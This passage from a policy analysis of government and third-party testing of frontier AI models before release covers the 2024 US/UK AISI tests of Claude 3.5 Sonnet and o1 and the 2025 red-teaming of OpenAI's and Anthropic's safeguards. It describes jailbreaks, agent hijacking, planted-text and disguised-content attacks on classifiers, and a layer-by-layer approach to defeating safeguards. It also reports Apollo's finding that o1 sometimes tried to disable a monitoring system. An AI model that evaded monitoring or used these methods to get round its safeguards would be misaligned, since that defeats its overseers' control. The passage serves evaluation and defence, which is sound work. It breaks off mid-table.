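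Public testers also make mistakes unrelated to their funding. NIST, the agency that houses the American testing centre, ran regular tests of face recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues say this changed only after outside researchers published the Gender Shades audit. NIST then found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Raji and colleagues also criticise the US Food and Drug Administration for largely deferring to companies' own benchmarks when it assesses AI medical devices.

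The 2023 test checks only whether the developer has given up control and hardly covers who gains it. A minister who wants a company to invest, or who dislikes a topic, could influence all four decisions without the developer doing anything. British ministers made a decision about scope in 2025, when they removed bias and freedom of speech from their institute's remit, and the American centre's record since 2025 raises the same question of political influence. It would be sensible to ask the four questions about the government as well: who appoints the evaluators, who can rule out a subject, who can stop a test, and who can hold back a report.

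It is hard for one body to be independent of both companies and governments. This is a reason to have several kinds of evaluator, since a company and a government will rarely want to hide the same things. Private evaluators have their own funding problems, but they can publish what a government would prefer to leave out, if their contracts allow it.

### Matching scrutiny to risk

Examining every model as closely as the most dangerous one would waste scarce evaluators' time. Raji and colleagues mention restaurant hygiene grades, which shifted inspectors' time away from more serious hazards. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want scrutiny to rise with the risk a model poses. Nobody can measure that risk directly in advance, so they propose using proxies.

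Capability is the most important factor, and it raises the risk in two ways. A more capable model is more likely to have abilities that a criminal could use. Even if it has no such abilities, people will use it more widely and rely on it for more important decisions, so its accidents will do more damage.

Novelty matters because people understand a new kind of system less well. The paper counts a model as more novel if its developer used more data or computing power than before, or a new training method. Domain means what people will use the model for, and aviation, medicine and law enforcement are among the riskier settings. The last main proxy is the number of people the model might affect. The paper also lists susceptibility to accidents and potential for misuse, though these are close to risks themselves.

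The proxies can point in different directions. A small, familiar model that advises hospital patients would rank higher on domain and number of people, while a much larger model, trained by a new method and used only by the developer's own programmers, would rank higher on capability and novelty. The paper gives no rule for weighing the proxies against each other. Counting users can also understate the risk from the second model, because agents inside a company can reach outside systems before the public has access to them, as has already happened.

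Anderljung and colleagues draw an analogy with aviation, where certifiers scrutinize a change to an existing aircraft less than a new design. This seems sensible, but it works only if someone correctly judges how much has changed. The Boeing 737 MAX, which the paper uses elsewhere as an example of rushed certification, was an update of an older aircraft. AI developers face a similar temptation to describe a model as a small update. A modest amount of further training, or a new set of tools, can change what a model does more than one would expect from its version number.

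### Setting the level before anyone knows the capability

Capability is the most important proxy for setting the level of scrutiny, but the purpose of the examination is to find out what a model's capabilities are. Someone therefore has to decide how many evaluators to book, and for how long, before the results come in. The 2023 paper's solution is to predict capabilities from earlier models, then raise or lower the level of scrutiny as the model's actual capabilities become apparent.

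How well does prediction work? OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an unusually detailed example. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method and fitted a curve to their results:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used in training and $L$ is the final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ come from the smaller models, and $c$ is the part of the loss that more computing power cannot remove. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss shortly after the training run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

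Loss is a poor measure of danger because it doesn't show which tasks a model can do. OpenAI therefore also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, this time from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were good for most groups of problems, but OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It also limited the method to problems that every smaller model could solve at least once in many attempts, because very low success rates were too difficult to estimate.

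This restriction matters for safety because an evaluator worried about biological weapons wants to know about abilities that earlier models lacked, and the method can't predict an ability from models that never show it. OpenAI also reported a task on which earlier models did worse as they grew larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The overall capability of the best models is easier to forecast than their specific abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. A regulator could use this trend to guess that next year's models will need more scrutiny than this year's, but not to predict whether one of them could guide a novice through a particular laboratory procedure.

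It seems safer to start with a high level of scrutiny and reduce it if early results are reassuring. Evaluators can easily end a test early, but getting more time is hard once a company has announced a launch. The prediction also needs independent review, because the developer holds the smaller models and the training records, and a low prediction would save it time and money.

After a model is released, reports from users can show where more scrutiny is needed. Raji and colleagues point to the American system for reporting bad reactions to medicines, and to a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' later inspection results. Such reports have gaps because some groups complain less than others, as with people on low incomes, who are less likely to report problems in their streets.

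Anderljung and colleagues suggest that policymakers use a classification like laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. Later audit proposals have developed their own graded levels.

### Money and computing power

Anderljung and colleagues divide resources into time, money and computing power. They want evaluators' pay to be high enough to attract leading experts, and they want developers to supply the computing power, for example as query credits. Evaluators may need many queries. Catching an answer that appears once in a thousand attempts takes 3,000 attempts for each question, or 300,000 for a set of 100 questions.

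The paper also says that developers should provide the money, which is in tension with its demand that they give up some control over pay. A pooled fund could reconcile the two. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would rotate and have a protected channel for reporting interference. However, unless a law requires the contributions, a company could stop paying after a report it disliked. Evaluators would still need the developer's agreement to get access.

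### The case for six months

Among resources, Anderljung and colleagues make their most specific recommendation about time. They argue that frontier models of 2023 should have had at least six months of "external scrutiny or red-teaming" before release, and that riskier models should have more.

The paper supports this with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes it attributes partly to a certification process rushed by Boeing's competition over delivery dates. It also notes that new medicines and aircraft designs can go through several years of testing. The Boeing case shows how schedule pressure can weaken an examination, and AI companies clearly face such pressure, but it doesn't show how long an examination of a language model should take. The paper doesn't derive the figure of six months, and its only AI precedent is GPT-4, which it says received six months of evaluations before release.

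The system card for GPT-4 (a document describing a model's risks and the developer's tests) gives a different account of those months. OpenAI wrote that it spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", which included training the model to refuse harmful requests, building classifiers and running internal tests. Outsiders took part in some of this work. OpenAI began recruiting external experts in August 2022, about seven months before the March 2023 release, but the card doesn't state that they tested throughout. Sifted reported that one of them, Paul Röttger, said OpenAI had approached him in the autumn.

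Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, reported for the Financial Times that about 50 outside experts each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model. That is a modest total of 500 to 2,000 hours, roughly what one full-time employee works in three months to a year. Most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. Paying all the experts at that rate would have cost between $50,000 and $200,000.

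OpenAI also kept most of the decisions that bear on independence. It chose the experts, and it acknowledged that they mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its selection probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. It also controlled access to the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, but it could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at these tasks, but the final version had improvements in areas that had limited the earlier ones, such as the length of text it could work with. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final model with its own fine-tuning, which six more months with the early versions would not have made possible.

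So if the recommendation means six months of work by outsiders, it calls for considerably more than GPT-4 received. That doesn't make it wrong, but GPT-4 isn't evidence that the industry had already managed it.

GPT-4's testing offers some evidence that elapsed time is useful in itself. Lauren Kahn and other security testers told Murgia that the model's answers became considerably safer over the testing period. Röttger would report harmful answers, wait for OpenAI to fix them, and then try again. Thirty full-time evaluators could put in 2,400 hours in two weeks, more than the entire GPT-4 red team, but they might have no time to check whether the fixes worked. Windows Central quoted an anonymous person familiar with the GPT-4 tests who said that dangerous capabilities were found only two months in. If that single account is right, a much shorter test could have missed them.

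Later practice moved the other way. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarised a Financial Times investigation that found testers had only days to examine OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025. People involved complained of less thorough tests and too few resources. Some members of OpenAI's standing network of outside red-teamers may be needed for only 5 to 10 hours a year. OpenAI itself calls on the members, and it describes their work as a complement to third-party audits.

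### Six months in an industry that moves in weeks

The pace of competition is the obvious objection to a six-month wait. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the capabilities index for about a year, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times and has lasted a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that rate, the lead would change three or four times in six months. On Epoch's trend, the best score would also rise by about seven points, more than the difference between o1 and o3. A company that waited alone could therefore see its leading model fall clearly behind before release.

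The delay also creates safety risks. Customers may turn to a rival model that outsiders have examined less, and the waiting company still has a finished model that somebody could steal or its own staff could use unsafely.

However, the seven-week figure measures how quickly any company overtakes the leader, not the interval between one company's releases. A model can lose first place by a small margin and go on earning money for a long time. So a company loses something by waiting, but the index doesn't measure how much.

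A better reply is that six months of scrutiny need not delay release by six months. Anderljung and colleagues' recommendation counts time before release, and some of that time can fall before training ends. If outsiders start during development, as the paper recommends, they can prepare their questions, test unfinished versions and attack classifiers that the developer plans to reuse from an earlier product. By the time the final version is ready, they would know where its weaknesses are likely to be and could concentrate on what had changed.

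ARC's experience with GPT-4 shows that tests of early versions don't establish what the final one can do. Even if evaluators start early, they also need enough time with the release version to report serious faults and test the fixes. Starting early also requires the developer to let outsiders see a model while it is still secret, which gives the developer another chance to refuse access.

Requiring a minimum examination period for all developers would reduce the competitive penalty for complying, because every company would face the same delay. Boeing hurried to keep up with a competitor, and that kind of pressure is one reason to make the period compulsory. However, the rule would bind only companies under the regulator's authority, so foreign rivals could keep releasing models without waiting.

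Six months is hard to defend as a fixed wait after training for every new frontier model. It is much easier to defend as the minimum period of outside involvement for a model rated high-risk by the proxies. That requirement should also include a minimum time on the final version and an account of the work done, since a developer could otherwise meet it with 50 people working ten hours each.

### What to look for in a testing arrangement

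On independence:

- Who chose the evaluators, who paid them, and did they have other income from the developer?
- Could the developer rule out a subject or a method?
- Who decided what access the evaluators had, and could the developer withdraw it during the test?
- Could the evaluators publish an unwelcome conclusion without the developer's permission?
- If a government ran the test, could a minister or official narrow it, stop it or hold back the report?

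On proportionality:

- Who predicted the model's capabilities, from what evidence, and did they record the prediction before the tests?
- Did a more capable or more novel model receive more scrutiny than its predecessor?
- Did the developer call the model a small update, and did anyone outside check?
- Did the evaluators get more time or access when a result was worse than expected?
- Did the scrutiny cover use inside the company before release?

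On resources:

- How many days passed between the evaluators' first access and the release, and how many of those did they have with the final version?
- How many people worked on the test, and for how many hours?
- Did limits on queries or computing power cut any test short?
- Was there time to retest after the developer made repairs?
- Did the evaluators themselves say that they had run out of time?

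## The first government tests before release, 2023 to 2024

Government testing before release began with promises that AI companies made in Britain in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, told London Tech Week that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give British researchers early access to new models, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. At the Bletchley Park summit on 2 November, Sunak announced a broader promise that governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released".

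It was never clear how firm this promise was. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), the summit chair's statement, lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It begins by saying that these companies, ten countries and the European Union had recognised the importance of working together, but that recognition did not commit anyone to hand over a model. In a press release, the UK government (2023) described a plan to test models before and after deployment, with a role for governments where national security, safety or society was at risk.

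The government was more definite in a statement to the UK Parliament, which said companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models and welcomed commitments to let the new institute test frontier models before deployment. The word "appropriate" still left each company room to decide what testing it would accept. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was binding. In practice it was voluntary, because Britain had passed no law requiring access.

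Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of three civil society representatives at the summit table, praised the testing commitments. But she warned that a handful of private companies might entrench their dominance over the economy, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023).

### What UK AISI had received by mid-2024

By the spring of 2024 the promise seemed to have produced little. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, relayed a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with UK AISI before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico in April that testing before deployment was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

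In May, UK AISI's chair gave a more positive account in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). He wrote that the institute had tested one frontier model before its deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. He did not name the model or the companies. The institute now had more than 30 technical researchers. In April it had also tested several models that were already public, and even basic jailbreaks got past their safeguards.

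The two accounts are compatible, since the unnamed model could have come from Google DeepMind. Haven (2024) reports in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both kept their promise by June. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but Haven could not establish whether it had given UK AISI any before launch. So about seven months after the summit, only two of the ten companies were publicly known to have provided early access.

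The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, which draws on conversations with evaluators, acknowledges that access under the voluntary system allowed some study of how models behave. But it questions how reliable such tests are and how well they predict behaviour in real use. It adds that evaluators who don't know what is in the training data will struggle to tell whether a model has unexpected dangerous abilities. Many of the evaluators thought current practice suited companies better than it suited regulators or the public.

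### The American agreements of August 2024

In August 2024, US AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under which both companies would share models for testing before and after release. This was firmer than the Bletchley promise because it tied two named companies to one named tester. But as Haven points out, the full text is not public. The press release mentioned no means of enforcement and no consequences for a company that ignored the results, and it didn't define which findings would call for action.

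Outsiders can be sure about only one of the four decisions that affect independence: US AISI chose and paid its own evaluators. Without the text of the agreements, they can't tell whether a company could exclude a subject from testing, limit access or object to publication. The companies had no duty to tell the public about safety problems.

Haven also doubted that US AISI could hire the people it needed, since leading AI researchers could earn nearly $1 million in the private sector and NIST was reportedly short of money. US AISI could at least draw on British work. The two governments had agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would test models in compatible ways, and UK AISI shared test results with US AISI that summer.

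### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first joint test was of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. The institutes published their results on 19 November. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was the first time the two had shared results from parallel tests of a model before deployment.

US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests and advised each other on methods and interpretation. The tests covered biology, cyberattack skills, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes compared the new model with up to three that people could already use: the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. A new model adds less risk if existing ones can already do the same things.

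The evaluators mostly used sets of questions to test biology, but for cyber and software work they ran the model as an agent. Their software gave the model a task and some tools, such as a command line, and ran each command it proposed inside an isolated virtual computer. The model then received the output and proposed its next step, until it finished the task or ran out of steps. Before the scored runs, staff tried the setup on separate tasks and fixed faults that had limited the model's performance.

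Each cyber challenge hid a piece of text, called a flag, that the model had to find by exploiting a weakness in a system. The institutes counted a challenge as solved if the model found the flag in any of ten attempts, because a real attacker can also keep trying. These were the main scores:

| Test | Size | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK cyber, technical non-expert level | 29 tasks | 90% | 82% |
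| UK cyber, apprentice level | 14 tasks | 36% | 29% |
| US cyber (Cybench) | 40 tasks | 32.5% | 35% |
| US machine-learning engineering (MLAgentBench) | 9 tasks, 5 attempts each | 57% | 48% |
| UK software engineering | 6 groups of tasks | 66% | 64% |
| UK general reasoning | 6 groups of tasks | 47% | 35% |

In the machine-learning test, the model had to improve the quality or speed of another model. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant matching the best human result.

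On these scores, the upgraded Sonnet seems a modest advance on models that were already public. At UK AISI's apprentice level, which represents someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity, it led by one task, five to four. Every model failed the three tasks rated above that level.

UK AISI's experts then tested how much human help Sonnet would need to complete three tasks. On one, it could not write a working exploit even after they supplied the correct strategy and part of the code. This probing came closer than the fixed tests to the searching attitude that Anderljung and colleagues wanted, because the experts could respond to what the model had just done.

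US AISI's biology test used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research skills with scores from PhD-level experts for comparison. Given software for analysing DNA, Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences. It roughly matched them at reading data tables and did significantly worse at planning DNA cloning, correcting laboratory protocols and interpreting figures. US AISI acknowledged that it had tested ordinary research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons. UK AISI also had biology findings but didn't publish them.

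The safeguard results were the least favorable. US AISI used a language model to grade answers to harmful requests from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). When evaluators asked directly, 98% of answers scored 1. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5. In UK AISI's most successful test on a public set of harmful requests, Sonnet complied with 78% on a single attempt and with 98% at least once in five attempts. On harmful tasks that required tools, compliance rose from 13% to 84%.

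UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop determined people from getting harmful answers. Both institutes added that earlier research had found the same weakness in other public models. Most of these tests measured whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate, and they did not cover protections outside the model. The results show that the model's refusals were easy to defeat, but not how much harm someone could have done with the answers.

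### OpenAI's o1

The second joint test examined an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) repeated the biology, cyber and software tests and added the upgraded Sonnet to the earlier reference models.

The institutes did not test safeguards this time. Their version of o1 lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public one, so the results might not have applied to the released product, though the institutes don't give this as their reason.

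The early version also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff changed the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. The main scores were:

| Test | Size | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber (Cybench) | 40 tasks | 45% | 35% |
| UK cyber, technical non-expert level | Not stated | 79% | 90% |
| UK cyber, apprentice level | 13 tasks | 36% or 46% | 46% |
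| US machine-learning engineering (MLAgentBench) | 8 tasks, 10 attempts each | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering | 7 groups of tasks | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning | 8 groups of tasks | 57% | 58% |

The apprentice score appears twice because the technical report is inconsistent. Its summary gives o1 46%, but its results section gives 36%, as does NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Six out of 13 tasks is 46%, but no whole number of tasks out of 13 gives 36%, so either that score or the number of tasks is wrong. If o1 scored 46%, it equalled Sonnet, but if it scored 36%, it fell behind.

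On the American cyber test, o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. It solved one of those three on every attempt, another on three attempts out of ten, and the third on one out of ten.

OpenAI had reached a different view, reporting in the o1 system card that the model did about as well as o1-preview, or worse, on more than a hundred challenges of the same general type (OpenAI, 2024). It solved 13% of the professional-level challenges, against 16% for o1-preview, and OpenAI rated its cyber risk as low. The tasks and model versions differed, so both results could be right. But someone who read only the system card would have concluded that o1 brought no progress in this area, and US AISI's test gives a reason to doubt that. This is probably the clearest case in either joint test of outsiders adding to the developer's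 account.

The software scores are harder to interpret. In one group of tasks, where the model had to use external tools that might be faulty, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and o1-preview 73%. The trouble with tool calls seems a more likely explanation than o1 being so much less able than its predecessor. METR, which tested another early version for OpenAI, had similar problems and estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. If o1 had matched o1-preview on that group of tasks, its software engineering average would have been 57%, still well below Sonnet's 67%.

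In biology, o1 with software tools approached the experts' score on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It matched the experts on cloning questions when US AISI took its most common answer from 20 attempts. US AISI also rewrote 200 sequence questions so that models had to answer without options to choose from. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had made the models look more capable than they were. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the correct length was 379.

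US AISI was still unsure what these abilities meant for real-world risk. But OpenAI had concluded from its own tests that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and it rated the risk as medium. The published government results neither confirm nor contradict that judgement, because they concern a different question.

### How precise the scores were

The institutes reported most scores with a standard error, which indicates how much a result might have changed with a different selection of tasks. For a model that solves a share $p$ of $N$ tasks, the method in the o1 report comes to:

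$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N-1}}$$

The standard error is about 8 percentage points for o1's 45% on 40 cyber challenges, and about 13 for Sonnet's 36% on 14 apprentice tasks, which is nearly twice Sonnet's lead over the next model. The o1 lead on the American cyber test is more secure than the standard error alone would imply, because all the models faced the same challenges and o1 solved every one that any other model solved.

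The standard error does not account for changes in how the evaluators set up the test. When US AISI and UK AISI retested the upgraded Sonnet for the o1 report, its score rose from 32.5% to 35% on the American cyber test and from 36% to 46% on the apprentice tasks, of which there was one fewer. Its score on the machine-learning test fell from 57% to 49%. US AISI had changed the limits on each attempt, and the later average covers eight tasks, although the text refers to nine.

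So the score of nominally the same model could rise or fall by eight to ten points within a month, about as much as the gap between models in several rows of the two tables. These models are now obsolete, and their scores are mainly useful as a record of what government testers could measure in late 2024. The testers could establish that neither model was far ahead of its rivals on these tasks, but they couldn't rank the models reliably.

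### Time, access and expertise

Both technical reports mention "a limited period of access" but don't give its length. If US AISI's access began under the August agreements, it had Sonnet for less than three months and o1 for little more than four, and both periods may have been much shorter. Anderljung and colleagues recommended six months.

The lack of time affected the results. UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities and that further elicitation and manual probing would have been more informative. In its cyber tests, it tried only one type of agent with each model. Both institutes spent far less on each task than it would have cost to hire a human, so a user with a larger budget might have got more from the models. The institutes also expected ordinary users to find better techniques after release, so the scores are lower bounds on what the models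 could do.

US AISI had one form of access that customers lacked. According to an appendix to the Sonnet report, it used a helpful-only version of the model to grade answers in the safeguard tests, because the normal version might have refused to grade the most harmful ones. It published no capability scores for the helpful-only version, so readers cannot compare the model's capabilities with and without its protections. Neither joint report describes any fine-tuning, inspection of the models' internals or examination of training data.

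OpenAI also limited what its non-government testers could see. According to the o1 system card, Apollo Research had no access to the model's hidden chain of thought, and METR lacked information about how the model had learned to use tools. The institutes don't make clear whether they received more access or information. They also tested an unfinished version of o1, as METR did, and as ARC had done with GPT-4. For Sonnet, the technical report describes the tested model as both the public release and a pre-deployment version, so it is unclear how closely the tested model matched the released one.

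The tests did better on expertise. Specialists inside and outside UK AISI wrote 32 of its 47 cyber challenges privately, which made it less likely that the models had seen the answers in training. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, advised on one set of harmful requests. For o1, US AISI brought in cyber experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who read records of the models' attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. According to NIST, experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

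Unfortunately, the o1 report doesn't set out what the cyber experts concluded, so readers get little beyond the automated scores.

The institutes had less practice at running the tests. To its credit, UK AISI reported that it had not run some of the Sonnet tasks the intended number of times and might have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model. These problems suggest that it needed more time, since checking every attempt by hand is slow and it did not do so for many of the longer tasks.

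### What the developers and the public learned

Both developers received the findings before release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and its later summary of the o1 test. NIST doesn't say how long before, so it is unclear whether either company had time to fix any problems the tests found.

No public evidence shows that either company changed a release decision because of the tests. The finding most likely to justify a change was that Sonnet's safeguards were weak, but Anthropic still released the model. Anthropic may have strengthened some protections first, but the institutes published no retest that would show this. They also gave no verdict on the models' safety, in line with UK AISI's policy of not declaring any system safe.

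OpenAI mentioned the government tests in only one sentence of its system card, writing that the two institutes had evaluated "a version of the o1 model" and that the results were "not included in this report". The card describes the work of METR and Apollo Research in some detail, including Apollo's finding that o1 sometimes tried to disable what it took to be a monitoring system, so OpenAI was evidently willing to publish unwelcome findings from outsiders. It also had the institutes' findings by then, and it isn't clear who decided to leave them out.

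In the Sonnet report, the institutes named Anthropic's model and reported that its safeguards failed, which suggests that the company could not suppress an embarrassing conclusion. The evidence is weak, because the same flaw was already well known in rival models and the finding did Anthropic little particular harm. A finding that singled out one company would have been a better test of who controlled publication.

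UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models and gave no reason. This decision reflects government control over publication. Secrecy may well have been justified, but outsiders have to take this part of the testing on trust.

The government results came out four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's, so people who started using the models on release day could not consult them.

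## Government testing of safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025

The joint tests of 2024 showed that jailbreaks could easily defeat a model's own refusals, but the tests mostly left out protections outside the model. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had added filters and monitors around their strongest models. They let UK AISI and the US centre, now called CAISI, attack these defences repeatedly while company engineers repaired them. Both companies published accounts of the work on 12 September 2025.

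The safeguards mattered more than they had a year earlier. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its new product, ChatGPT Agent, could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it decided to treat the product as if it could, according to its system card, *ChatGPT agent*. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need stronger protection, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). If either model was that dangerous, the public's protection would depend largely on the safeguards.

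Testers mostly looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across a wide range of harmful requests. Making a biological weapon takes a long time and involves many separate problems, so a malicious user needs a method that keeps working and would get much less help from one that produces a single forbidden answer.

### CAISI and the security of ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent can browse websites and operate a computer for a user, so an attacker who took control of it could harm that user. This is a different problem from a user who wants to harm others. CAISI examined the risk of such attacks in July 2025, as part of a partnership with OpenAI that was already more than a year old. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built and later attacked the released product.

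CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws that, under certain conditions, would have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections seemed to make them unusable. It then combined them with agent hijacking, an attack that makes an AI agent act against its user's wishes, and the full attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day.

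This is a good example of a searching attitude, because an examiner with a checklist could have recorded the two flaws as unexploitable and stopped there. The work also needed people who understood both ordinary computer security and AI agents, because neither half of the attack would have worked alone.

OpenAI mentions early access but doesn't list any internal documents or special versions that CAISI received for this test. CAISI seems to have found the flaws after the product's release, so customers were probably exposed to them for a time.

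### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI worked on a defence with several layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with biological weapons. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model, the monitor, checked whether an answer was too dangerous to show. Automated systems and staff could also ban accounts. The layers were imperfect on their own. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult material, the model's training prevented unsafe answers to 88% of one set of prompts, and the monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content in another set.

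The testing began in May 2025 on OpenAI's o3 model with an earlier version of the safeguards. It continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again.

OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only versions of its models, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could read the monitor's chain of thought to see how it had reached a decision. OpenAI also switched off particular protections on request, including the system that bans accounts, and built special configurations when UK AISI's results suggested they would help.

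By the time OpenAI published the ChatGPT Agent system card in July, four rounds of testing by UK AISI had found seven universal attacks, all of which also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven. By September, OpenAI had received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI. The two totals may be counts of different things, so their difference is not a reliable count of the new attacks UK AISI found after July. OpenAI gives no repair times for any of these vulnerabilities.

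Some faults were in the monitor, which certain universal jailbreaks could get past. Others were configuration mistakes that let harmful content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Testing the model alone would have missed those mistakes. OpenAI's repairs included engineering changes to the product, corrections to how it enforced its policies, and further training for its classifiers. It also used UK AISI's jailbreaks as a test set to measure improvements to the monitor.

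### Both institutes and Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's main defence was a set of language models called Constitutional Classifiers, which screened requests and answers for a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" of prohibited, borderline and acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them.

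CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of these classifiers, on models including Opus 4, released in May, and Opus 4.1, released in August. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the relationship grew over about a year from consultations into continuing access, with daily contact during critical periods. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes Opus 4.1 as an incremental update that did not require a new full evaluation under the company's own policy. Retesting the classifiers still made sense, because a company can change a safeguard substantially while barely changing the model.

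Anthropic gave the testers systems with every level of protection, from none to the full set, so they could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. They used helpful-only versions to measure the models' abilities and judge how harmful an answer was. Anthropic also shared the design of its safeguards, its records of known weaknesses, its internal safeguards reports, and detailed content rules that included specific prohibited requests. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, so they learned more from each attempt than whether it had failed.

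The institutes found that planted text could mislead the early classifiers and that several methods of disguising harmful content got past them. They also built automated systems that gradually improved an attack, one of which turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic says it patched the weaknesses to planted text and improved its detection of disguised content. In response to one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards, because it concluded that patching that attack alone would leave the underlying weakness in place.

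Anthropic doesn't say how many faults the institutes found, which institute found which, or how long the repairs took. In May it aimed to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a fault, but it doesn't say whether it met that target. It says the testers found faults both before and after release, but not how many remained when customers got access. Anthropic describes the testers' access more fully than OpenAI does, but gives less evidence of the results.

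### Why repeated tests with inside information find more

A harmful answer has to get past every layer of a defence. Suppose there are three layers, and an attacker has 100 ideas for getting past each one, of which only one works. An attacker who sees only the final result may have to try every combination:

$$100 \times 100 \times 100 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

A tester who can switch layers off can attack them one at a time, which takes at most $100 + 100 + 100 = 300$ attempts. These figures are invented, and the real saving would be smaller, because a method that beats one layer may make an attack on another fail. The example still shows why it helps testers to control each layer separately.

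Scores and explanations also help testers refine their attacks. A tester who sees only that a request was blocked can't tell how close it came to getting through, but one who sees the classifier's score can keep the changes that lower it. Switching off account bans lets the tester continue after mistakes that would get a real attacker banned.

Repeated testing can reveal faults that access alone can't. An obvious fault can hide a subtler one, since nobody needs to exploit the subtle fault while the obvious one remains. A repair may also be incomplete or create a new weakness, and a single test at the end leaves no time to find out. Anthropic adds that testers who work on a system over time learn it well enough to find more complex faults.

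Early testing also leaves time for larger repairs, such as redesigning the safeguards. METR made a similar point about its three-week test of GPT-5, which covered other risks, including whether the model could copy itself. It said that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed, because OpenAI could have been using the model internally before METR received access.

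The results in the system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5*, allow a rough comparison between UK AISI and other testers who tried to get past the biological safeguards:

| Testers | Effort on GPT-5 | Result against all the layers together |
|---|---|---|
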